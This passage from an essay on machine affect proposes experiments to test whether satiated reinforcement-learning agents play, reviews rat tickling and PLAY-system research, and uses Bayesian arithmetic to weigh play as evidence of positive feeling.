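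A practising agent should keep using a familiar toy until it has mastered the skill, and should ignore a new toy if it can't learn anything from it. If it misses a day, it may later practise for longer to catch up. Overfeeding gives it more time before it has to look for food, so it will often practise more. But where foraging is dangerous, it may do better to rest, like the fullest animals in Mallpress and Špinka's model.

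### An experiment

Metoyer's code is public and includes a way to replay trained agents, so it would be a reasonable starting point. Researchers would have to change the world, the needs and the starting conditions. The numbers below are only suggestions.

1. Build a small world with food and toys. The agent has an energy level with a set point of 100, and gets food by pushing seed pods against a wall until they crack. The world also contains balls and blocks that it can push but that never supply anything it needs. The pods give the agent a serious reason to push things, so that observers have something to compare its play with.
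2. Train five groups of 20 agents, each agent from a different random start. One group has only the homeostatic reward. The second also has a novelty bonus, the third a play reserve, and the fourth a pod-cracking skill that improves when the agent pushes balls. The fifth has all three additions. Start each episode at a random energy level between 40 and 160, so that the agents learn what to do when they are hungry, satiated and overfed.
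3. Check that the agents can feed themselves and keep their energy near 100. Decide beforehand how to treat those that cannot, because Metoyer's agents showed how easily a failure to learn can look like play.
4. Freeze each agent's policy, so that it goes on acting but stops learning.
5. Test each agent for 200 steps at energy levels of 60, 80, 90, 100 and 140. Hold the level fixed during each test, so that a satiated agent does not become hungry halfway through. Leave the pods in place, because a hungry agent with no food to look for might push a ball for lack of anything better to do.
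6. Repeat the tests at 100 and 140 after 500 steps without toys, with toys the agent already knows, and with only 20 steps of life left.
7. Cut the recordings into short clips and draw every agent as the same plain dot. Ask two people who do not know the agent's group or energy level to score the clips.

Freezing the policy makes the comparison fair, but the agent can then respond only to what it can sense or remember. It needs an energy reading, a record of how familiar each toy is and a clock showing how much of its life is left. Agents with a play reserve or a skill need readings for those as well. Without a clock, an agent would behave the same near the end of its life as at any other time, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it was not practising. The skill also has to be a number in the simulated world, like the animal's skill in Mallpress and Špinka's model, because a frozen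 agent cannot learn a new one.

The four groups with at most one addition would show how agents with each mechanism behave in practice, which is not always what the formula predicts. Metoyer's formula for how tempting it would be for an agent to keep picking up the key predicted that making agents care less about later rewards would reduce the number that got stuck to at most 2 in 10, but 7 in 10 still got stuck, the same as before. The results did not support 9 of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses, most of which were on record before the runs that tested them. Researchers should likewise write down their predictions about play before training any agents.

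A quicker version would use Sanyal's scanning agent, which needs no training. An experimenter could repeat the play test with the body budget held low, at its set point and high. An agent that infers its needs, like the one Solms and colleagues describe, would need a longer test, because its energy estimate would take time to adjust after the real level changed.

### Scoring the behaviour

The observers need to see what an agent did just before and after each contact with a ball, because a count of contacts could include accidental ones. Pellis and Pellis describe a gosling that runs back towards its parents, bumps into a sibling on the way and gets into a brief tussle. An observer who scored the running and the tussle separately might record two kinds of play, although the gosling was only trying to get back to its parents and the tussle was an accident. An agent on its way to a pod could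 also hit a ball by accident.

For the first criterion, researchers can take the toys away and check whether the agent feeds itself less well. An agent whose skill improves with play may fail this check over a lifetime, but not over a single test. For the third, researchers can compare how an agent pushes balls with how it pushes pods. The agent might leave a push of a ball unfinished, or push a ball much further than it would push a pod. The fourth requires sequences that recur with some variation. A program can measure this, but people should check its results, because a rigid loop and a varied game can have the same number of pushes. Researchers can apply the fifth criterion directly by choosing in advance how far energy may be from its set point, say 5 units, when play begins.

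An experiment on bumblebees suggests how to test the second criterion, that the behaviour is rewarding. Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play* describes how 42 bees had access to two coloured chambers, one with movable balls and one empty. When the researchers later offered both colours without balls, the bees preferred the colour they associated with balls. Burghardt, who was not involved, told National Geographic that the study included one of the "best experiments" on animal play because it tested his criteria carefully.

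Copies of the agents that can still learn could take the same test in two coloured rooms. Researchers would have to keep energy, food and the number of visits equal in both rooms, or the agent might prefer one for some other reason. They should also leave out any reward for play during the final choice, so that the result depends on what the agent learned earlier. A preference for the room where it had played would show that playing had been reinforcing, but not whether it had also been pleasant.

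In an earlier part of the study, individual bees rolled balls between 1 and 117 times. If artificial agents differ as much, an average could hide a few very playful agents among many that never play, so researchers should report each agent's results. They should also avoid drawing conclusions about play in general from tests with toys alone. Pellis and Pellis report that animals that do more of one kind of play do not necessarily do more of the others. An agent that ignores balls might still run about in an open space or chase a partner.

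### Controls

An agent moving at random will sometimes push a ball, so the clips should include a random policy. A stricter comparison would shuffle the order of a trained agent's actions. The shuffled agent would attempt as many pushes as the original, but any organised game would disappear.

Testing the effect of the novelty bonus requires training a separate group of agents without it. Once a policy is frozen, the agent no longer uses rewards, so switching off the bonus at that point would change nothing. The same is true of the play reserve and the link between ball-pushing and skill, so researchers would have to compare the group that has all three components with three others, each trained without one of them. Sanyal's agent is an exception because it recalculates its score before every move, so an experimenter could switch off its bonus in the middle of a run.

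Half the agents in every group should train in a world where playing uses exactly as much energy as resting. Otherwise all the overfed agents would have an extra reason to play, because playing would burn off their surplus faster.

If playing and resting affected an agent's needs equally, an agent rewarded only for reducing drive, with no food to look for, would earn the same reward from either. Training would favor neither, so the agent might develop any habit. There would be little to explain if 20 such agents had 20 different habits, but none of the four mechanisms predicts that nearly all of them would play with the balls in a similar way.

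If low energy also makes the agent move more slowly, it may play less only because it is weak. The experimenter can check this by giving a satiated agent a false low-energy reading. If the agent stops playing although it can still move normally, the effect comes from the reading, not weakness. Hunger might also reduce all of the agent's activity, so researchers should record the share of its active time that it spends with toys. Allison and colleagues mention a study of young mink in which daily changes in object play seemed to be a side effect of changes in general activity.

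Hunger might also make an agent push balls more, if the pushing is misdirected foraging, as the otters' rock juggling may be. By contrast, Allison and colleagues cite Japanese macaques that handled stones more often and for longer during periods when people fed them several times a day. To check for misdirected foraging, the experimenter could make some balls look like seed pods and others look quite different. A hungry agent that mainly pushes the pod-like balls is probably looking for food.

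### Which results would support which mechanism

The table shows what an agent with each mechanism should do, assuming it has learned its task and can sense what it needs to. Playing and resting use the same amount of energy in every row except the second.

| Test | Burning a surplus | Novelty bonus | Need to play | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | No preference for play | Plays with new toys | Plays until the need is met | Plays while it can improve |
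| Overfed, and play uses more energy than rest | Plays | Plays more | Usually plays more | Usually plays more |
| Overfed, with equal energy costs | No preference for play | Plays about as much as when satiated | Same, or less under some formulas | Same or more, unless foraging is dangerous |
| After a spell without toys | No change | No change, unless novelty returns | Plays more | May practise longer to catch up |
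| Familiar toys | No change | Plays less | No change | No change until it masters the skill |
| Near the end of life | No change | No change | No change | Plays less, unless the skill pays off at the end |

A decline in play as an agent's energy falls from 100 to 60 would match the pattern in hungry animals, but it would not identify the mechanism. The novelty bonus, the need to play, and practice could each produce the decline, because a hungry agent has food to look for.

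A need to play and a novelty bonus that recovers with time are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both would make an agent play more after a period without toys. The experimenter could wait until the agent stops playing and then swap its ball for a new one. An agent with a recovering bonus should start playing again, while one that has met its need to play should not. If the agent starts again, but also plays longer after 500 steps without toys than after 50, even when every toy is new to it, it probably has both.

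## What play in a satiated agent would show about positive affect

If researchers found an agent that reliably played when its needs were met, and worked out which mechanism was responsible, they would still have to decide whether the agent enjoyed playing. Biologists face the same question about animals and have studied it most closely in rats.

### Why researchers think rats enjoy play

When young rats play-fight, they make short chirps at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. In *Laughing Rats?*, Panksepp and Burgdorf (2010) describe experiments from the late 1990s in which they produced the same calls by tickling rats. The experimenter ran their fingers quickly over a rat's body and repeatedly pinned it on its back, much as a playful young rat would. A listener who did not know the experimental conditions counted the chirps with a bat detector. Tickling the whole body produced the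 most calls. Tickling the front part of the back, where touch matters most for starting play, produced more than tickling the rear.

Several findings connect the calls with play. At about six weeks old, rats that touched their partner's back more often during play also chirped more when tickled the next day (a correlation of about 0.5), but this link was gone two weeks later. Pairs of rats played less after fifteen minutes of tickling, as if it had partly satisfied their need to play, while a vibrating foam pillow had no such effect. Bright light and the smell of cat, which suppress play, also sharply reduced the calls.

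Rats seek tickling out, too. In one test, 21 young rats could cross a box to reach a hand, which then tickled them for fifteen seconds. They took 19.2 seconds on average on the first trial and 6.9 on the fifth. Panksepp and Burgdorf describe no untickled comparison group for this test, so some of the improvement may have come from the rats getting used to the box. *Tickling induces reward in adolescent rats* (Burgdorf and Panksepp, 2001) provides stronger evidence, because the rats worked for tickling and came to prefer a place they associated with it. The calls, playfulness and keenness for tickling also seem to be inherited together. In *50-kHz chirping (laughter?) in response to conditioned and unconditioned tickle-induced reward*, Panksepp and Burgdorf (2000) bred separate lines of rats that called a lot or a little when tickled. The high-calling line played more and was quicker to learn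 a task rewarded with tickling.

Play with other animals is also a reward. Held and Špinka describe young chimpanzees that learned to press levers for food or company. The chimpanzees found play as rewarding as fresh fruit, their favourite food, and more rewarding than petting or ordinary chow.

All of this shows that animals want to play, but not necessarily that they like it. Two experiments come closer to measuring how tickled rats feel. In *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion* (Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson, 2020), 16 rats dug for food in one material just after tickling and in another after a control procedure. When later given a choice, they preferred the material they had met after tickling, and the rats that had called more during tickling preferred it more strongly (correlation 0.89). How quickly a rat approached the experimenter's hand did not significantly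 predict either its calls or its preference. Approach speed may therefore be a poor measure of pleasure, although 16 rats are too few to rule out a moderate link.

Rygula, Pluta and Popik (2012), in *Laughing Rats Are Optimistic*, taught 26 rats to press one lever for sugar water after one tone and another lever to avoid an electric shock after a second tone. They then played a tone halfway between the two and counted pressing the sugar lever as optimistic. Tickling made no significant difference to the rats as a whole. But the 13 rats that called most while being tickled, about 60 times in 30 seconds on average, were more optimistic after tickling than after simple handling. The other 13 averaged 5 calls and showed no such increase. The result would be more convincing if it did not depend on splitting the rats into two groups, but a generally optimistic temperament cannot explain it, because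 each rat was compared with itself.

The wider literature is encouraging but uneven. In *Rat tickling*, LaFollette, O'Haire and colleagues (2017) found 56 experiments, only 22 of which had a control for tickling. In those 22, tickling generally increased 50-kHz calls and reduced signs of anxiety, but researchers often did not report what they had done to prevent bias. In *Refinement of tickling protocols to improve positive animal welfare in laboratory rats*, a more recent preregistered experiment, every form of playful handling produced more calls than a motionless hand did.

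### The PLAY system

Panksepp attributed social play and its pleasure to circuits below the cortex of the mammalian brain, which he called the PLAY system. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) tested how much play depends on the cortex by removing it from newborn rats. When these rats later played with each other, they pinned their partners about half as often as intact rats did, but their play looked essentially normal and they invited others to play just as much. *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats* describes a second experiment, in which rats without a cortex showed the same drop in pinning but attacked and defended themselves as often as other rats. Rats without a cortex probably play with less finesse. According to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, rats need the cortex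 to adjust their play to a particular partner, but not to produce the full range of playful movements.

These experiments locate the urge to play but not the pleasure of it, so someone who thinks that feelings require a cortex could accept every result and conclude that the operated rats played without feeling anything. Panksepp (2010) answers this objection in *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play* with evidence from electrical stimulation. He argues that wherever stimulation makes an animal produce an organised emotional behaviour, the animal will also work to get or avoid the stimulation. People stimulated in the same areas commonly report liking or disliking it.

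Drug studies also link play to positive affect. Held and Špinka report that morphine increases social play in rats and that naloxone, which blocks opioids, reduces it. Morphine in one of the brain areas involved also makes rats lick their lips and paws more after tasting sugar, which researchers take as a sign of liking. But nearly all this evidence concerns social play in rats, and the results for tickling are less consistent. Opioid drugs did not alter the calls in the breeding study, but a year later Burgdorf and Panksepp found that naloxone reduced them in isolated rats and increased them in rats housed with others.

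Even real laughter doesn't always indicate positive affect. Panksepp and Burgdorf note that some neurological patients laugh by reflex and find it distressing, so they put more trust in calls that rats learn to make in anticipation of tickling. When a coffee-scented hand followed a rat around for fifteen seconds before each tickling, the rat soon began to chirp at the hand.

### Where play and welfare come apart

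An animal that plays a lot is often doing well, as we would expect if play is usually pleasant, but there are exceptions. Held and Špinka mention young rats that played more after surgeons damaged part of their sense of smell, which is unlikely to have improved their welfare. Play-fighting can also be a way of asserting dominance, and may then be stressful. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* similarly argues that social play may involve emotions ranging from attachment to conflict.

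Webber and Lee (2020), in *Play in Elephants*, found that captive Asian calves spent the most time playing and wild African calves the least. They had expected wild calves to play more because they have more playmates to choose from. But wild calves also have to keep up with their families, find food and avoid predators, while captive calves may play because little else is happening. The study included only 15 captive calves, but the same explanation could apply to a robot that plays when left with a full battery in an empty room.

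Researchers have mostly compared play in animals kept in poor conditions with play in animals kept in adequate ones. They have rarely studied it in animals known from other evidence to be feeling very good. Play might therefore indicate that an animal's life is tolerable rather than bad, without indicating that it is happy. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, conclude that play alone is not enough to show that a rodent's welfare is good.

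Hunger can also reduce play without reducing signs of pleasure. Young rats play much less after a day without food, but when Panksepp and Burgdorf tickled rats that had not eaten for eighteen hours, the rats chirped at least as much as when they were full. The optimistic rats in the experiment with the tones were also on restricted food, at about 85 per cent of their normal weight. A hungry rat may still be able to enjoy play but have a more urgent need to find food. If so, the relaxed field is a much better guide to when animals are free to play than to when they can feel pleasure.

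### What carries over to an artificial agent

The argument about rats relies on people's reports that play and the stimulation of certain brain areas feel good. Rats have similar circuits, inherited from a common ancestor, and those circuits produce similar behaviour, so it is reasonable to think that rats have a similar feeling. Panksepp and Burgdorf acknowledge how much this argument depends on shared ancestry. They write that if chirping and laughter evolved separately, studying one will reveal less about the other.

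The strongest part of the case that rats feel positive affect when they play is that they share opioids, a PLAY system and ancestry with humans, who can report their feelings. An artificial agent has none of these, so the remaining evidence is mostly behavioural. The comparison with rats is still possible, since people who think octopuses have feelings also have to rely more on what octopus brains do than on how closely they resemble human ones.

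Some of that behaviour is much weaker evidence of positive affect in a machine. Researchers had to run experiments to discover that rats will work for play and return to places where they have played. A reinforcement learning agent with a bonus of 10 points for play will do both because its learning rule makes it repeat whatever earns points, so the result only confirms that the program works. A response like the rats' to the ambiguous tone would be more informative, because rewarding play doesn't guarantee that an agent will interpret an unrelated signal more favourably afterwards.

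### How far one observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule can quantify how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis, "affect", is that the agent can have positive feelings, and the odds are the probability that it can divided by the probability that it cannot.

odds after seeing play = odds before × (chance of play with affect ÷ chance of play without affect)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If play is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and seeing play changes nothing.

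In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, all designed with a novelty bonus, 50 have affect. When satiated, 80 per cent of the agents with affect play, and so do 70 per cent of those without it, because the bonus works whether or not an agent feels anything. That makes 40 playing agents with affect and 665 without it. Seeing an agent play therefore raises the probability that it has affect from 5 per cent to 5.7 per cent (40 in 705).

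The table compares this with two other cases. All the percentages are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Why the agent might play | Chance of play with affect | Chance of play without affect | Likelihood ratio | Probability of affect after seeing play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule makes it play when full | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| It has a novelty bonus | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 5.7% |
| Nothing in its design favours play | 40% | 4% | 10 | 34% |

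The simulated foragers belong in the first row. In the last row, play is less common among agents with affect than in the other two rows, but it is far better evidence of affect because it is so rare among agents without affect.

The starting probability matters too. With a likelihood ratio of 10, someone who began at 50 per cent should end at 91 per cent, while someone who began at 0.1 per cent should end at about 1 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about what an experiment found and still disagree about whether the agent feels anything.

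### Findings that would count for more

Play would be the strongest evidence of positive affect if nobody had designed the agents to play. In the experiment on needs and play, this would mean finding similar games among nearly all the agents that gained no reward by playing.

Even so, behaviour can be undesigned without being felt. Metoyer did not intend any agent to spend its life grabbing a key, and that behaviour turned out to result largely from a technical setting in the learning method. Researchers would have to rule out accidents of that kind before using figures like the 4 per cent in the table as evidence of positive affect.

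The case for positive affect would also be stronger if one internal state caused both the play and a range of other behaviour. In people, a good mood affects many things at once. St John Wallis and colleagues review evidence of something similar in animals. For example, horses in a positive state were quicker to stop responding to a signal that no longer brought a reward.

An experimenter could adapt the test with the tones. The agent would learn that one signal means food on the left and another means it should move right to avoid damage. It would then either play or sit idle, with its energy level the same in both cases, and afterwards receive a signal halfway between the first two. A second test could measure trade-offs, such as how much cold the agent will put up with to reach a toy, and whether it accepts more risk after playing.

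If play changed both results, the experimenter could look for an internal quantity that rises during play. The experimenter could then raise that quantity artificially in an agent that has not played and, as the reverse test, hold it constant in an agent while it plays. Such interventions are much harder in a rat. If the optimism appeared when the quantity was raised and disappeared when the quantity was held constant, the quantity would serve part of the function that a mood serves in an animal.

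Finding a state that affects several behaviors would not settle whether an agent has positive affect, because a programmer can program one directly. Sanyal's agent has valence and arousal variables that affect its choice of route, its scanning and its caution through the same formula. The formula makes these behaviors change together, so their correlation is not evidence of feeling. The correlation would be more surprising in an agent whose training had never rewarded it.

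The Bayesian arithmetic also depends on whether a second finding is independent of the first. In the last row of the table, 58 agents play, of which 20 have affect and 38 do not. If 60 per cent of the players with affect and 20 per cent of those without it also became optimistic after playing, an agent that did both would have a 61 per cent chance of having affect. But if whatever makes an agent play also always makes it optimistic, all 58 would become optimistic and the probability would stay at 34 per cent.

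Optimism also has a simpler explanation. An agent that has just been rewarded may reasonably estimate that rewards are currently common, and apply that estimate to a signal it is unsure about. A sceptic will call this mere estimation and not a mood, but someone who defines moods by what they do may answer that keeping such an estimate is what a good mood is for.

### Mechanism, mimicry and life

Solms holds that a state with the right functions is a feeling, and he argues that the study of consciousness should start with affect rather than vision. Two people could perhaps see red and green the opposite way round and behave identically all their lives, but someone whose pleasure and pain were swapped would seek out injuries and soon die. How an affect feels therefore seems closely tied to what it does. Solms and colleagues concede that this argument limits what an affect could feel like if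 it is conscious, but does not prove that anything with the same function must be conscious.

Solms and colleagues also answer the complaint that an artificial agent only does what its programmers made it do. They point out that human addiction is a hijacked reward signal too, and that evolution programmed the people who suffer from it. No human could meet a demand for behaviour with no mechanism or programming behind it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that programming rules out feeling, but it does not make programmed play good evidence of feeling. They do not claim that it does, since they want to judge an agent by its mechanism.

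An experimenter who knows an agent's entire program and situation can calculate in advance that it will play. By Bayes' rule, watching it play then adds no evidence of positive affect, and the remaining question is whether a mechanism of that kind feels. Behaviour is more informative when nobody understands the mechanism, as is often the case with a trained neural network, because it is evidence of what training has produced.

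Damasio would also ask whether the agent has a body that it can fail to maintain. On his view, play in a robot that could wear out or break would deserve more attention than the same movements in a program that has no body to maintain.

Researchers who are unsure which theory of consciousness is right may prefer the marker approach of Butlin and colleagues, which Sanyal also followed, because it combines features from several theories and uses evidence from both inside a system and its behaviour. Its weakness is that researchers can't check how much each marker should change the estimate. They have no set of machines already known to have feelings against which to test a figure like the 40 per cent in the table.

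The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised a more specific problem with behavioural markers. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the signs of feeling that people find persuasive. The coding assistants that invented sports on a virtual island, for example, had learned from enormous amounts of text in which people play games and say they enjoy them, so they were likely to behave playfully whether or not they felt anything. A homeostatic agent trained from scratch in a small world has never encountered a description of fun and has nobody to imitate. Its play would be better evidence of feeling in this respect, even if it looked much duller. Its designer could still have built the play in, so the researcher has to examine the reward as well as the training data.

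The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. It is appealing because everything we are confident has feelings is a living thing that must constantly rebuild itself to avoid dying. A simulated agent's "energy" is a number whose set point the programmer could have placed at zero, and no living thing dies when it runs out. On this view, the starting probability that an ordinary simulated agent has feelings is so low that no amount of play would raise it much.

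Solms and colleagues reply that Seth himself explains affect by processes such as active inference, which do not require any particular material. They say he accepts that robots with real needs for energy and repair could be "artificially alive" and even conscious. Seth could answer that those processes are necessary but not sufficient for affect. If their report is right, though, the two sides could still agree on which machines to study. The Nao that died of simulated thirst would be a poor choice because its real battery was recharged between runs, whereas a robot that had to find its own electricity and maintain its own joints would be a better one.

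### Satisfied without pleasure, happy without play

Being satiated doesn't necessarily feel good. Jirkof and colleagues note that normal weight and low stress hormones don't show whether a laboratory rodent is in a good state or a neutral one. A drive of zero doesn't show this for an agent either, because drive measures only how badly off the agent is.

A satiated agent might even play to escape something mildly unpleasant, as captive elephants with little to do may. An experimenter could investigate this by giving the agent the ambiguous-signal test when it is hungry, when it is full and idle, and when it is full and has just played. If the agent became more optimistic after eating but no more so after playing, its play would add nothing detectable to the absence of need. If playing raised its optimism further, that would be some evidence of a positive state. It would not prove one, because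 the idle agent might have been bored and play might only have returned it to neutral. The test can't rule this out, since it compares states with one another without showing which is neutral.

The absence of play does not show that an agent lacks positive states. According to Jirkof and colleagues, adult laboratory mice rarely play in standard shoebox-sized cages but often do when they have plenty of space. Many healthy adult animals seldom play. An agent with no toys and only two possible movements cannot play however good it feels, so its failure to play is no evidence about whether it feels good. If Solms's theory is right, his agent might feel relief on reaching an energy supply without ever having a reason to play.

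When an agent could play but does not, the probability that it has affect falls only slightly, based on the numbers used earlier. Of the 1,000 agents with a novelty bonus, 10 with affect and 285 without it never play, so the probability that an agent that never plays has affect is 3.4 per cent, down from 5 per cent at the start. A change in the same individual would be more informative. Jirkof and colleagues regard the absence of play as a warning sign when an animal is in a situation that would normally produce it. An engineer whose robot suddenly stopped playing might likewise want to know why, but should first check whether its novelty bonus had run out.
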